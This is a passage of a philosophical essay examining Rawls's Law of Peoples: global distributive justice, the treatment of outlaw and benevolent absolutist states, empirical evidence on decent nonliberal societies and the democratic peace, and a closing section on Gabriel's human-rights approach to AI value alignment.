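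Rawls had also argued in the lecture that hierarchical societies would reject egalitarian principles because those principles are liberal. Pogge and Tan find this implausible. A government can refuse its subjects the vote and still welcome a fairer distribution between countries, and Pogge expects the main opposition to come from rich liberal states. But Tan points out that equality between countries could leave the labourer as poor as before if her rulers kept the money. A cosmopolitan also wants equality within each country, which would require asking decent peoples to change their domestic institutions. Peoples can therefore agree to share wealth without giving up Rawls's toleration, as long as each people decides how to divide its own share.

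In a footnote on page 119, Rawls reports Pogge as saying that a later version of his own view has a target and a cut-off point, and wonders how much then separates it from the duty of assistance. Pogge's 1994 tax has a target of a kind, since it aims to enable the poor to meet their own needs with dignity. But Pogge also wants the tax to keep restraining inequality once no burdened societies remain, when Rawls's duty would have ended.

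### Rules without a criterion

Pogge's 2004 essay contains an objection that would apply even if peoples should make the contract. In the domestic original position, the parties choose a criterion that citizens then use to judge and revise their institutions. Whether a country should have private ownership of factories, for example, depends on which system satisfies the criterion in its circumstances. In the international original position, the parties choose rules directly, so peoples have no agreed standard by which to revise them.

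If rich countries propose a treaty that extends drug patents by ten years, a poor country may sign because it needs access to their markets. The eight principles then require it to comply. Rawls wants peoples to correct any unjustified distributive effects of their cooperation (p. 43), but Pogge asks how they are to tell which effects are unjustified. The domestic difference principle would answer that question, and Rawls gives peoples no similar principle.

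Rawls warned in his domestic theory that a long series of fair bargains can produce an unfair result, as those who gain an early advantage use it in the next round. Pogge thinks the same happens between countries. He cites figures that put the income of the fifth of the world's people in the richest countries at 30 times that of the fifth in the poorest in 1960, and 74 times in 1997. Rapid growth in China and India has since narrowed the gap between countries on many measures, so the tendency is less regular than those figures suggest. But a criterion of fairness would be useful whichever way the gap moved, because peoples need to judge whether a proposed patent rule is fair before they see the result.

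Freeman replies that representatives who don't know their people's wealth would not approve rules biased towards the rich. This is a reason to reject blatantly one-sided rules, but it doesn't help governments choose between two patent treaties, either of which might be fair.

### Social cooperation

Freeman's main defence is that distributive justice presupposes social cooperation, which he thinks differs in kind from trade between countries. A person can't opt out of her society's laws, which the state enforces. Without some society she would not acquire language, reason or a conception of her own good. Property depends on political decisions about ownership, contracts and inheritance. Relations between peoples normally rest on treaties, and societies can exist and even flourish with little of the trade that treaties regulate.

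He concludes that there would be nobody to apply a global difference principle and nothing to apply it to. In Rawls's theory, legislators and judges use the principle to design the laws under which people produce and own things, partly so that workers can share control of capital, rather than to redistribute wealth already produced. No world legislature could do this. If each government tried to apply the principle for the world's poorest, it would control only its own laws, not those under which most of the poorest live. If governments applied it to trade alone, they would affect only a small part of the world's wealth and might discourage trade.

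This is a good argument against extending Rawls's difference principle to the world, but a weaker one against the resources tax, which needs no common law of property. Freeman concedes that Rawls's rejection of any global distributive principle is harder to defend than his rejection of a global difference principle. Freeman would allow a temporary distributive principle to make up for past exploitation, and thinks a more permanent one could become appropriate if global institutions grew extensive enough.

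The argument also shows why everyone needs a society, but not why a society should keep everything its territory yields. Exclusive national ownership of oil is one possible rule among others, and a government can profit from a sale only if foreign buyers and courts recognise that rule. Pogge therefore denies that it is a neutral starting point from which a tax would take something away. Full ownership imposes as much on countries without oil as a tax would impose on countries with it.

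Nili defends Rawls by appealing to a different part of his domestic theory, the self-respect that citizens gain when the public institutions of a sovereign state affirm their equal rights. On this reading, self-respect is the core of the theory, income matters less, and distributive equality belongs among people who share such institutions. This explains why economic equality might stop at the border. It gives less support to tolerating Kazanistan, whose public institutions deny the Christian lawyer equal status with Muslims.

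### Legitimacy

Leif Wenar thinks that cosmopolitans expect the Law of Peoples to answer a question Rawls wasn't asking. In *Why Rawls Is Not a Cosmopolitan Egalitarian* (2006), he argues that Rawls's later work is mainly about when some people may legitimately use political power over others. Power is legitimate if its holders exercise it on terms that the people subject to it can reasonably accept, and Rawls looks for such terms in ideas that they already share.

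Citizens of a democracy share the idea that they are free and equal, so legitimate power there has to respect their equality. Wenar thinks that the political ideas the whole world shares, such as those in the United Nations Charter, mostly concern how countries should treat one another, so legitimate global rules should treat peoples as free and equal. This interpretation implies only that global rules may not impose on everyone an idea of equal citizenship that many people reject. It doesn't imply that the labourer matters less than a citizen of a rich country.

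Wenar's account makes sense of several features of the book, including Rawls's indifference to inequality above the cut-off point and his concern to show that decent peoples could accept the same law. But it depends on a judgment about which ideas the world shares. If Chen is right about the constitutions, those ideas may include the equality of persons.

Who is subject to global power also matters. Peoples sign patent treaties, but the labourer pays more for her medicine, and her government enforces the patent against a local firm that would sell her a cheaper copy. Wenar can reply that she has a say through that government. In a democracy she can vote against the ministers who signed the treaty, but in a decent hierarchical society she can only ask the body that represents her group to object.

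## What may be done about societies that fall below decency?

The Law of Peoples also binds governments that never agreed to it. A regime that refuses to comply, by attacking its neighbours or violating its own members' human rights, is an outlaw state. Rawls says that liberal and decent peoples "simply do not tolerate" outlaw states (p. 81). These peoples may condemn an outlaw state, impose sanctions on it and, in grave cases, use force against it.

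### Danger and abuse

Rawls gives two grounds for this policy and tends not to separate them. The first is that outlaw states think they are entitled to go to war whenever it serves their interests, so all peoples are safer if these states change or if others force them to. The second is that human rights bind every society whether or not its rulers accept them, so a government that enslaves its members violates the Law of Peoples even if it threatens nobody abroad.

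Nazi Germany was both dangerous to other states and abusive to its own people, but a state can be only one of these. A democracy that invades its neighbour for oil may treat its own citizens well, and a state that persecutes a minority may not want anyone else's territory. On page 90, Rawls defines outlaw states in the main text by their readiness to go to war, and he adds in a footnote states that persecute their own people but do not threaten others.

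A people under attack may fight at once, with help from its allies, but human rights abuses within a society only start a longer process, which may end in force if the abuses are grave. Martin (2007), in *Walzer and Rawls on Just Wars and Humanitarian Interventions*, finds the same justification for both uses of force, the defence of people's human rights to life and liberty. On this view, a country protects its own inhabitants' rights when it resists invasion and other people's rights when it stops a massacre abroad.

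Rawls asks by what right peoples may interfere with a state that violates human rights, and answers that refusing to tolerate such states is "a consequence of liberalism and decency". Martin objects that this explains why liberal and decent peoples act as they do but does not justify it. Rawls also says that outlaw states are aggressive and that everyone is safer if they change. That is a justification, but it applies only to dangerous states.

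### From criticism to force

The long-run aim is to bring every society to honour the Law of Peoples and join the Society of Peoples. Rawls describes the means on page 93 and in a long footnote to it:

1. **Public exposure.** Peoples use the United Nations or an alliance of their own to publicise a regime's cruelties. Rawls thinks even outlaw regimes care somewhat about criticism, especially if they cannot dismiss the law behind it as merely Western.
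2. **Refusal of assistance.** They deny the regime economic and other aid.
3. **Exclusion from cooperation.** They keep it out of arrangements that benefit their members, such as a trade organisation.
4. **Sanctions.** They impose diplomatic and economic penalties, such as an embargo.
5. **Force.** They intervene militarily if the violations are egregious and sanctions have failed.

Rawls doubts that criticism will work without firmer measures. He leaves the choice among them to political judgment about the likely consequences, and says philosophy has little to add. Trying sanctions before intervention suits slavery, which can last for centuries, better than genocide. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, too fast for an embargo to stop them. Rawls's requirement that sanctions fail first makes sense only if peoples may skip them when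 they would obviously come too late.

Refusing assistance also harms people. Kreide argues that it is unfair to the people of a dictatorship, who usually bear no responsibility for it and are too oppressed to change it, and that it would be cynical to let them suffer in the hope of bringing the government down. Rawls's own view of war strengthens her objection. He says that the leaders of an outlaw state are criminals but that its civilians are not responsible for its wars (p. 95), and civilians are surely no more responsible for a government that persecutes them. He could reply that such a regime would steal the aid. That would justify sending food through the Red Cross instead of the finance ministry, but not withholding it, since subsistence is one of the rights he wants the regime to honour.

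### A harmless society that keeps slaves

Rawls's hardest case is in note 6 on page 93. He imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs. It does no harm to any law-abiding people, but it holds its own lower class as slaves and keeps the younger ones available for human sacrifice in its temples. The case raises the question of whether other peoples may interfere with such a society simply because it violates human rights.

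Rawls thinks other peoples should first try tactfully to persuade the rulers that they cannot take part in social cooperation without honouring human rights, and that cooperation would benefit them. If that fails, peoples may impose sanctions. If sanctions fail too and the offences are egregious, he says, intervention "would be acceptable and would be called for". "Called for" suggests that peoples who can stop the offences ought to do so.

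The claim that everyone is safer if outlaw states change does not support this conclusion, because Rawls has stipulated that the society is harmless. He does say that outlaw states affect "the international climate of power and violence", and other rulers might take human rights less seriously if liberal peoples traded happily with a state that sacrificed children. But invading a country that threatened nobody would also affect that climate, since weak governments might start to arm. Freeman suggests that governments that abuse their own members tend to endanger the peace, which might justify watching the society closely, but not a war against one that everyone knows to be peaceful.

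One of Rawls's rules seems to forbid intervention to protect human rights. He says that well-ordered peoples wage war only against states whose expansionist aims threaten them (p. 94). But elsewhere he allows war in self-defence and, in grave cases, to protect human rights (p. 79). The two passages are consistent only if he meant the rule on page 94 to cover defensive war alone.

In the footnote itself, Rawls argues that a system driven by slavery and the threat of sacrifice is not a system of cooperation, so it cannot be part of an international one. This is a good reason to refuse the society a trade agreement, because foreigners who bought its gold would profit from the slaves who mined it. It is not a reason to send an army, since refusing to trade already keeps slavery out of the international system, even though it does not free the slaves.

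The best ground for intervening is the slaves' own claim. A girl waiting for sacrifice has a right to life that binds her rulers whether they recognise it or not. Her government is violating that right, so she can look only to outsiders for help. Rawls's theory contains what this argument needs, and Martin's account of just war relies on it. But the argument starts from what a person is owed, whereas the parties to the Law of Peoples represent peoples, so none of them represents her as an individual.

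Rawls expects peoples to develop wider sympathies over time. At first they want other societies to be well-ordered because such neighbours are peaceful, but after long cooperation they come to care about one another and finally act on the ideals of their civilisation (pp. 112–113). By then they might free the girl for her own sake. This describes how their motives may improve, but her right holds even before they do.

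A cosmopolitan will ask why the girl's claim can justify a war if the Christian lawyer's claim in Kazanistan cannot justify a tariff. Rawls can sensibly answer that death and slavery are far more urgent than exclusion from a court. But he would then be comparing the claims of two individuals, which is how cosmopolitans think he should have reasoned all along.

Rawls treats isolated "primitive" societies differently because, he says, we have no way to influence them. Criticism and embargoes wouldn't work, since both need some contact, but soldiers could still reach these societies. A better reason not to send soldiers is that they and their diseases might destroy the people they were sent to save.

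If peoples did invade the slave-holding society, Rawls's limits on war would still apply. They could not bomb its capital to end the war quickly, because he lets peoples attack civilians only in a supreme emergency, which Martin reads as a threat to the survival of a well-ordered society. After the war, they would have to leave the society with an autonomous, well-ordered regime (p. 98). Since decent peoples are well-ordered, the victors could insist on abolition and a consultation hierarchy, but not on multiparty elections.

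The invasion might still be wrong because of the harm it would do. Suppose the temples kill 200 people a year and an invasion would kill 20,000, many of them slaves. That is as many deaths as a century of sacrifices, although the invasion would also free the surviving slaves. Martin insists on asking whether a rescue can succeed without massive and self-defeating losses.

### Neither member nor target

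A benevolent absolutism, ruled by a kind monarch who consults nobody, is the mildest case. Other societies may not use sanctions or force against it, but it cannot join the Society of Peoples. It does not qualify for assistance either, because only the monarch's unwillingness keeps him from consulting his subjects.

| | Kazanistan | The kind monarch's country | The slave-holding society |
|---|---|---|---|
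| Is it a member of the Society of Peoples? | Yes | No | No |
| May others impose sanctions to change it? | No | No | Yes |
| May others invade to change it? | No | No | As a last resort |
| May it fight an invader? | Yes | Yes | Rawls gives it no such right |
| May a liberal government pay it to reform? | Rawls advises against it | Rawls doesn't say | Rawls doesn't say |

The monarch's country may defend itself because the right of self-defence does not depend on membership. Rawls gives it to any society that is nonaggressive and honours human rights, even if its culture "may not be high in our eyes" (p. 92). Huseby (2018) explains in *In or Out?* that since law-abiding peoples may not attack such a country, its only possible invaders are outlaw states, and it would be absurd to say that it must submit to them. Its people also have a good deal to lose, including security and freedom of worship.

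The country can sign treaties and trade with anyone willing, and its neighbours must leave it alone. But it has no vote when the Confederation of Peoples sets standards for trade, and no claim on the cooperative bank. If its harvest fails, Rawls's eighth principle does not clearly entitle it to help, because that principle concerns societies whose unfavourable conditions keep them from becoming well-ordered.

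This status is less stable than it looks, because the monarch's lack of membership automatically keeps his country out of beneficial arrangements, and such exclusion is also one of the measures that peoples may use against outlaw states. Suppose the Confederation's members cut tariffs among themselves, and his country's exporters lose half their sales. Rawls can say that the members are not punishing him, since they would treat any non-member alike, but the effect on the exporters would be much like that of a sanction. To keep his promise that a society that honours human rights is safe from economic sanctions, Rawls would have to let the monarch's country join at least some trade arrangements as a non-member.

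Maffettone (2016), in *Should We Tolerate Benevolent Absolutisms?*, argues that Rawls's view of toleration is not inclusive enough, and that the best reconstruction of the argument for tolerating decent peoples gives no conclusive reason to exclude benevolent absolutisms. His case is stronger if toleration rests on a people's willingness to keep fair terms than if it rests on respect for their political life, because the monarch's subjects have no part in that life.

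Huseby looks for real countries that combined extreme concentration of power with very little political terror, and finds Oman, Qatar, Bhutan and Saudi Arabia in some years since 1976. He calls the examples only suggestive. His measure of terror covers abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, but not religious freedom. Saudi Arabia forbade non-Muslims to worship in public in those years, so it was probably an outlaw state by Rawls's test.

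### Too much force, or too little?

Shue (2002), in *Rawls and the Outlaws*, objects that Rawls offers only just war principles to guide relations between peoples and outlaw states. This is slightly unfair, since Rawls does list milder measures, but he gives no rules for them. He says in detail whom soldiers may attack, but not whether an embargo may cover medicines or when peoples must lift it. These omissions matter because an embargo can kill more people than a short war. *Preventing Military Humanitarian Intervention*, which compares Rawls with Jürgen Habermas, also finds that both neglect what peoples could do short of military force. Governments that have worked out only when they may fight are more likely to be unprepared to act before force is the only option left.

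The threshold for invasion is also vague. Martin points out that if one justification supports every right on Rawls's list, but only some violations merit an invasion, some further standard must separate them. Rawls offers only words such as "grave" and "egregious". Martin thinks Rawls would reserve armed force for such things as mass murder and slavery, and would have supported sanctions but not an invasion to end apartheid in South Africa. As evidence, he cites the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who credits Rawls with suggesting the embargo against apartheid as an example. Rawls also lets alliances of well-ordered peoples act outside the United Nations, so the governments that want to intervene may themselves decide whether an abuse is grave enough. Rawls would answer that any precise rule would sometimes forbid a rescue that everyone could see was needed.

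Huseby thinks Rawls allows too little pressure. He considers a ninth principle requiring every society to be well-ordered, but decides that it would not clearly permit sanctions, because a society can break some of the principles without becoming liable to sanctions. So he adds a human right to meaningful political participation. The kind monarch would then be violating human rights, and other peoples could impose sanctions on him when this was reasonable and useful. Huseby does not add a right to democracy, which would make Kazanistan a violator too.

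His argument has force, because a consultation hierarchy gives people a way to seek reform, while the monarch's subjects can only hope that his heir is as kind as he is. But sanctions would fall on those subjects, who have even less influence over their government than the people of Kazanistan. The amendment would also endanger the monarch's right of self-defence, since, as Huseby recognises, a country can hardly have a right to resist a justified intervention. To protect that right, the amendment would need to add that denying people a say is never grave enough to justify an invasion.

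Huseby also exaggerates when he says that other peoples have no way to put pressure on the monarch. They may criticise him publicly, and private groups may pay for a council or a free newspaper if he permits it. A liberal government might offer him money to set up a consultation hierarchy. Rawls advises against such payments to decent peoples because he wants them to decide their own future and does not want liberal foreign policy to look coercive. The first reason is weaker here, since the monarch alone decides his country's future and the reform would give his subjects a say in it.

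## Do decent nonliberal societies exist, and can peace with them last?

Kazanistan is imaginary, and Rawls never claims that any actual country is decent. The Law of Peoples does not presuppose that decent hierarchical peoples exist, any more than it presupposes that reasonably just democracies do. If we set the standards very high, "neither exists" (p. 75). Rawls calls his remarks conceptual (p. 75, note 16), because he asks only whether we can imagine such a society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed. Some writers hold that full democratic and liberal rights are necessary to prevent violations of human rights. Rawls does not dispute this and says it may be true.

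Rawls cannot ignore whether decent nonliberal societies exist. On page 79 he assumes that decent hierarchical peoples "exist, or could exist", and he concedes that if history and political thought showed such regimes to be always, or nearly always, oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". Governments also need to know, since they must decide how to treat China or Oman, and a theory about the imaginary Kazanistan helps them only if some real country resembles it.

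### Looking for real cases

Stephen Angle's *Decent Democratic Centralism* (2005) looks for a coherent and defensible alternative to liberal democracy in China. Under democratic centralism, the official principle of the Chinese state, lower bodies in theory elect and advise higher ones, whose decisions then bind everyone. Angle asks whether a reformed version might be legitimate, first by the standards of contemporary Chinese political theory and then by Rawls's idea of a decent society, which he uses critically. He looks especially at how much pluralism a decent society can accommodate and at existing Chinese institutions that might help bring one about.

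Angle's candidate is a reformed China. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. A state that does this fails Rawls's test however well it consults its other members. Angle's China is therefore hypothetical, like Kazanistan, but it could develop from existing institutions.

The American political scientist Michael Doyle, whose research on peace between liberal states Rawls cites, contrasts three ways of governing the world in *One World, Many Peoples* (2006). The world could be governed as one people, as two sets of peoples of which only one is free, or as many peoples who make their own rules for peace and cooperation. Under the third arrangement, peoples would also deal with emergencies by measures that all decent states would accept. Doyle has since asked whether Rawls's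 liberal peoples actually exist, according to a summary of his 2023 lecture from the American Academy (2023) in Berlin.

### Is Oman decent?

Defenders of Rawls have suggested Oman as a decent society, while Huseby listed it among possible benevolent absolutisms. Oman resembles Kazanistan more closely than China does. Islam is the state religion, and the sultan makes the final decisions. Omanis elect a Consultative Council, which reviews draft laws and can question the ministers responsible for public services, but the law forbids political parties.

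Oman easily meets Rawls's condition that a decent people have no aggressive aims. It stayed out of the Saudi-led war in Yemen and has often hosted talks between Iran and the United States. Its treatment of other religions is also close to what Rawls allows, since Christians and Hindus may worship at government-approved sites.

Oman's treatment of critics is harder to defend. The penal code of 2018 sets three to seven years in prison for insulting the sultan, and three to ten for insulting religion. Human rights groups regularly report arrests over online comments. Rawls does not count a free press as a human right, so censorship alone would not disqualify Oman. But he requires officials to answer dissent on its merits, and they don't do this when they imprison critics. The law on insulting religion also threatens freedom of thought, which he does count as a human right.

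Migrants, who make up about two-fifths of Oman's population, raise a different problem. In *I Was Sold* (2016), Human Rights Watch described foreign domestic workers whose employers had taken their passports, withheld their wages and in some cases kept them in forced labour. A migrant's right to stay depended on her employer, so a worker who ran away risked arrest. The government could argue that Rawls speaks of securing human rights for "all members" of a people, and that migrants are not members. But it would be strange if a society could count as decent because the people it kept in forced labour were foreigners.

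On this evidence Oman is not decent, but it could become so without multiparty elections. It would have to stop jailing critics, protect its migrants and let the council question ministers about defence and foreign policy too. Oman is therefore stronger evidence that a decent society is possible than that one exists.

### Repression in nonliberal states

The critics whom Rawls declines to dispute can cite statistical research. In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) compared the level of democracy in 147 countries from 1976 to 1996 with each government's use of political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killing. Earlier studies had generally assumed that each step towards democracy reduces repression by a similar amount. Using methods that do not assume this, Davenport and Armstrong found that more democracy made no discernible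 difference to repression until a country passed a certain threshold, after which repression fell steadily as democracy increased.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2005) divided democracy into its parts and found much the same pattern. Only countries with the highest levels of democracy had better human rights records. Party competition seemed to matter more than the other parts, and limited accountability generally held back improvement. This is awkward for Rawls because limited accountability without party competition is a fair description of a consultation hierarchy. Officials have to listen and reply to people who object, but those people cannot replace them.

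A later study is more helpful to Rawls's defenders. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014) tested how well the proposed causes of repression predict it in data held out of the analysis. Few of the causes improved the predictions much. Democracy predicted some kinds of repression far better than others, which Hill and Jones attribute to overlapping definitions. For example, a government that jails opposition leaders is both repressive and undemocratic by definition, so the correlation reveals little about causation. They recommend more research on legal systems, which is relevant to Rawls because a decent people could have an independent judiciary without elections.

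None of these studies treats decent societies as a separate category. Suppose that of sixty hierarchical regimes, three honoured human rights for fifty years and the others tortured their opponents. Hierarchy would be strongly associated with torture, but the three would still be the societies Rawls has in mind. Research of this kind can show that decency is rare, and that liberal governments should look closely at any regime that claims to be decent.

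The rarity of decent societies may still be a problem for Rawls, because he says "nearly always", and fifty-seven out of sixty counts. Perhaps he means only that such a record would give every people a strong reason to choose liberal democracy. It would not follow that liberal peoples may impose sanctions on the three societies that honour human rights and consult their members.

### How many nonliberal regimes there are, and how they are changing

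V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, measures democracy by combining the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026) uses its data to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 57 hold multiparty elections that fall short of being free and fair, and 35 are "closed", the lowest category. Only 31 of the democracies are liberal, and they contain 7 per cent of the world's population. In 2025 the United States dropped out of the liberal democracies for the first time in more than fifty years.

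V-Dem would presumably class Kazanistan as a closed autocracy, along with North Korea, because its rulers do not compete in elections, so the category cannot identify decent societies. Some of V-Dem's separate measures come closer to Rawls's criteria. The table shows how many countries changed substantially on each measure between 2015 and 2025.

| Measure | Worsened | Improved | Does Rawls require it for decency? |
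|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | 44 | 11 | No, apart from dissent through the consultation hierarchy |
| Deliberation, meaning that governments give public reasons and respect counterarguments | 26 | 11 | Yes, in a limited form |
| Freedom of association | 24 | 5 | Not as a human right |
| Clean elections | 22 | 7 | No |
| Rule of law | 22 | 7 | Yes |

The declines in deliberation and the rule of law matter for decency, unlike the decline in clean elections, because a decent people needs rulers who answer objections and courts that defend the law in public. The figures for torture matter most. Nord and colleagues find that freedom from torture has deteriorated substantially in 33 countries, and for the first time it is among the twenty indicators with the most widespread decline. These totals cover every kind of regime, so they don't show how many countries have stopped being candidates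 for decency.

The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. A government that abolishes elections could in theory replace them with a consultation hierarchy, but such governments usually want less criticism rather than a different channel for it.

Eighteen countries are becoming more democratic and 44 more autocratic, but 70 per cent of the autocracies that begin to democratise complete the change. This gives mild support to Rawls's hope that decent peoples will reform themselves, but it doesn't show that recognition by liberal governments helps. Begby says there is no empirical evidence that tolerated societies will liberalise, or that tolerating them is the best way to encourage this.

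He also cites research by the economist Paul Collier and his co-authors, who found that democratisation makes a return to civil war more likely in poor countries that have recently had one. A plausible explanation is that a new democracy loses the power to suppress rebels before it has dealt with their grievances. Collier thinks democracy may be highly desirable in such countries, but concludes that they may need other measures to secure peace. His findings support patience about reform because of the risk of war, whereas Rawls's main reason for patience is respect.

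### The evidence for a democratic peace

Rawls's hope for a stable Society of Peoples depends on evidence that democracies don't fight one another. He calls this pattern as close as anything we know to "a simple empirical regularity" in relations among societies (pp. 52–53). Researchers usually test it by following pairs of countries year by year and counting the wars. Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett did this for 1946 to 1986 in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace* (1993). They included only pairs that were neighbours or contained at least one major power, since other pairs seldom have occasion to fight. Among more than 29,000 observations, they found 32 wars, none of them between two democracies.

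War is so rare that even this much data leaves some doubt. Suppose a tenth of the observations were pairs of democracies. If those pairs had fought as often as the others, they would have had three or four wars. Their record of none is impressive, but two or three new wars would weaken that evidence considerably.

Rawls makes a more precise claim than that democracies never fight. He says that peace between them becomes more secure as each comes closer to having five features (p. 50):

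1. Fair equality of opportunity, especially in education.
2. A decent distribution of income and wealth.
3. Government as the employer of last resort, or some equivalent policy.
4. Basic health care for everyone.
5. Public financing of elections and publicly available information about policy.

Rawls uses this claim to explain apparent counterexamples to democratic peace. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and he attributes this to monopolistic and oligarchic interests that acted without the public's knowledge (p. 53). The explanation is plausible, but it risks making his hypothesis impossible to refute. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, although both had elected governments. If we decide after the war that Pakistan was not democratic enough, no war will ever count as evidence against the hypothesis. A fair test would score countries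 on the five features in advance and then check whether those with high scores fight less.

Most of the historical studies that Rawls cites define democracy roughly as regular elections with opposition parties, a parliament with real power and participation by at least 10 per cent of adults. Rawls admits that his own definition goes well beyond this. Doyle likewise observes that Rawls's standards for liberal peoples are more demanding than those usually associated with the democratic peace.

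The loose definition may help the case for decent peoples. A country could meet it while denying the vote to all women and most men, and nineteenth-century Britain also had an established church. If such countries kept peace with one another, equal citizenship did not produce that peace. They were not decent, since several were conquering empires, but their relations with one another suggest that unequal societies with a parliament and the rule of law can keep a long peace.

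Piras (2015), in *A Refutation of Democratic Peace Assumptions in Liberal Projects for Global Order*, questions the assumption that the democratic peace is a sound and unchanging feature of international politics. There is also a practical reason for doubt, because a peace that depends on democratic institutions can weaken when those institutions do. Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's measure of how far Congress constrains the American president fell by a third in 2025. If legislatures help keep democracies from going to war, that decline also matters to other countries.

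### Do nonliberal states keep the peace?

Rawls cites research by John Oneal and Bruce Russett that finds three factors reduce conflict between countries: shared democracy, trade, and membership of international organisations. Decent peoples would lack the first but could have the other two, though these do not guarantee peace. Thailand and Cambodia, which Nord and colleagues class as electoral autocracies, trade with each other and both belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), but they fought for five days along their border in July 2025.

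Nonliberal states differ considerably in how warlike they are. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the American political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of dictatorship start military conflicts. Regimes led by a single strongman or by military officers were more belligerent. Civilian regimes in which powerful insiders could hold the leader to account were no more belligerent overall than democracies. She argues that a leader takes fewer risks if colleagues who are wary of war can punish him for losing one.

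Weeks's finding is the best evidence that peace with decent peoples could last, because it suggests that accountability matters more than elections. But accountability requires people who can act against the leader. Kazanistan's representative bodies can object to a war and demand a reply, but Rawls does not say that anyone can remove a ruler who ignores them. If nobody can, Kazanistan's peacefulness depends on its rulers' beliefs about *jihad*, and a new ruler may hold different ones. Rawls could reduce this risk without requiring elections, for instance by giving a council the power to block a declaration of war or depose the ruler.

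Peace between liberal and decent peoples also depends on how other states behave. Rawls accepts the French political theorist Raymond Aron's view that peace by satisfaction lasts only if it is general. One strong state bent on expansion is enough to restart the cycle of war and preparation for war (p. 48). Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has had this effect in Europe, where countries that do not threaten one another are rearming. A stable Society of Peoples that covered only part of the world would therefore still need large armies, and a decent people with a large army is more dangerous if it stops being decent.

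### What would count against Rawls?

If no country is decent today, that would not refute Rawls, because one might exist later. It would damage his view more if decent regimes always became abusive, because liberal peoples would then have no decent society to tolerate for long.

Kuwait shows how this could happen. The emir appointed the government, but for decades an elected parliament questioned ministers and sometimes forced them out. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. Article 15 of the Universal Declaration, which forbids arbitrarily depriving anyone of a nationality, is among those Rawls accepts as human rights proper. Kuwait may never have been decent, given its treatment of migrants and stateless residents. But its emir removed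 the main check on his power by decree, and Kazanistan's rulers could presumably do the same.

Bhutan moved in the opposite direction. Its king gave up most of his power and the country held its first parliamentary elections in 2008, and V-Dem now places it just above the threshold for democracy. Even here the evidence is mixed, because the monarchy drove out tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking residents in the early 1990s.

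A proper test would need many more cases. Researchers would have to list the regimes that met Rawls's criteria at some date, without looking at what became of them, and then follow each for perhaps fifty years. If most became liberal, the hope of reform would seem justified, but decency would look like a stage toward liberalism, and Rawls would have less reason to give it a permanent place in ideal theory. If most stayed decent, he would be right to treat decency as a lasting alternative. If nearly all became abusive, he would have to change more than his account of toleration. The duty of assistance and the reconstruction of defeated outlaw states both aim at liberal or decent institutions, and peoples who knew that decent institutions do not last would have good reason to aim only at liberal ones.

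Even if a third of decent regimes became abusive within fifty years, liberal peoples could still recognise decent regimes, but they would need to agree in advance on when to withdraw recognition. A single unjust arrest would not justify withdrawal, but waiting for mass expulsions would be too late. Rawls gives no rule for the cases in between, such as a ruler who suspends his consultation hierarchy for four years and promises to restore it.

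## What has been proposed for a plural world after advanced AI?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some writers have begun to ask how people who disagree about morality should live together once it exists. One answer is that a civilisation could divide its territory or resources among groups with different values and let each group govern its own region. If a liberal democracy had a neighbour that resembled Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined decent nonliberal society, it would face his question of whether liberal peoples should tolerate decent nonliberal ones.

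Some writers expect a plural world because they think moral disagreement will survive any increase in intelligence, so no single way of life will ever suit everyone. Others want one because they expect any ideal society we designed now to contain serious moral mistakes, and would rather keep several societies going. Still others fear that whoever controls the most capable AI could impose one culture on everybody else. Much of the work closest to Rawls, however, addresses the narrower problem of what rules AI systems should follow when the people they affect disagree.

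### Aligning AI with human rights

Researchers call the task of making AI act in accordance with human values "alignment". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whose values these should be. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, takes his starting point from Rawls:

1. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, reasonable people would go on disagreeing about it.
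2. Anyone who built that theory into powerful AI would therefore be imposing it on people who reject it.
3. So designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can all endorse, each for their own reasons.
4. Human rights are a promising source of such principles, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them.

Gabriel cites Rawls's 1999 work for the idea that nonliberal societies might also have principles of justice that their own members endorse. This suggests that AI should follow the principles of whatever society it operates in. Gabriel thinks this rule would work only up to a point. Some societies have oppressive practices with wide support, and groups with decent motives still come into conflict. Like the Internet, AI may also be hard to divide by territory.

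Gabriel is more generous to nonliberal societies here than Rawls is. He says that people in both kinds of society live under principles they have endorsed, which largely avoids domination. Rawls requires a decent people to consult its members but not to win their endorsement, and the Christian lawyer in Kazanistan doesn't endorse its principles. If an AI system screened candidates for the highest court by those principles, it would reject her. Rawls's list of human rights wouldn't prevent this, but a longer list such as the Universal Declaration would, because it includes equal access to public service.

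Gabriel doesn't settle which list of rights to use. Rights against interference have wide support but give AI designers little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also doubts that a global consensus on AI exists yet. A survey he cites found that 84 sets of ethical principles for AI converged on words such as "fairness" but differed over what those words required. Corporations had written the largest share of them, and regions including Africa and Central Asia had little part in the debate.

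In the same article, Gabriel suggests choosing principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance. He thinks people who didn't know their wealth or social standing might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off, anywhere in the world. Rawls refused to apply such a principle between peoples. Gabriel takes the idea of a global consensus from Rawls's work on peoples and the standard for sharing benefits from his work on citizens. Only the standard requires the parties to the agreement to be individuals, and Gabriel doesn't discuss how the two ideas fit together.

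### Rights that bind machines

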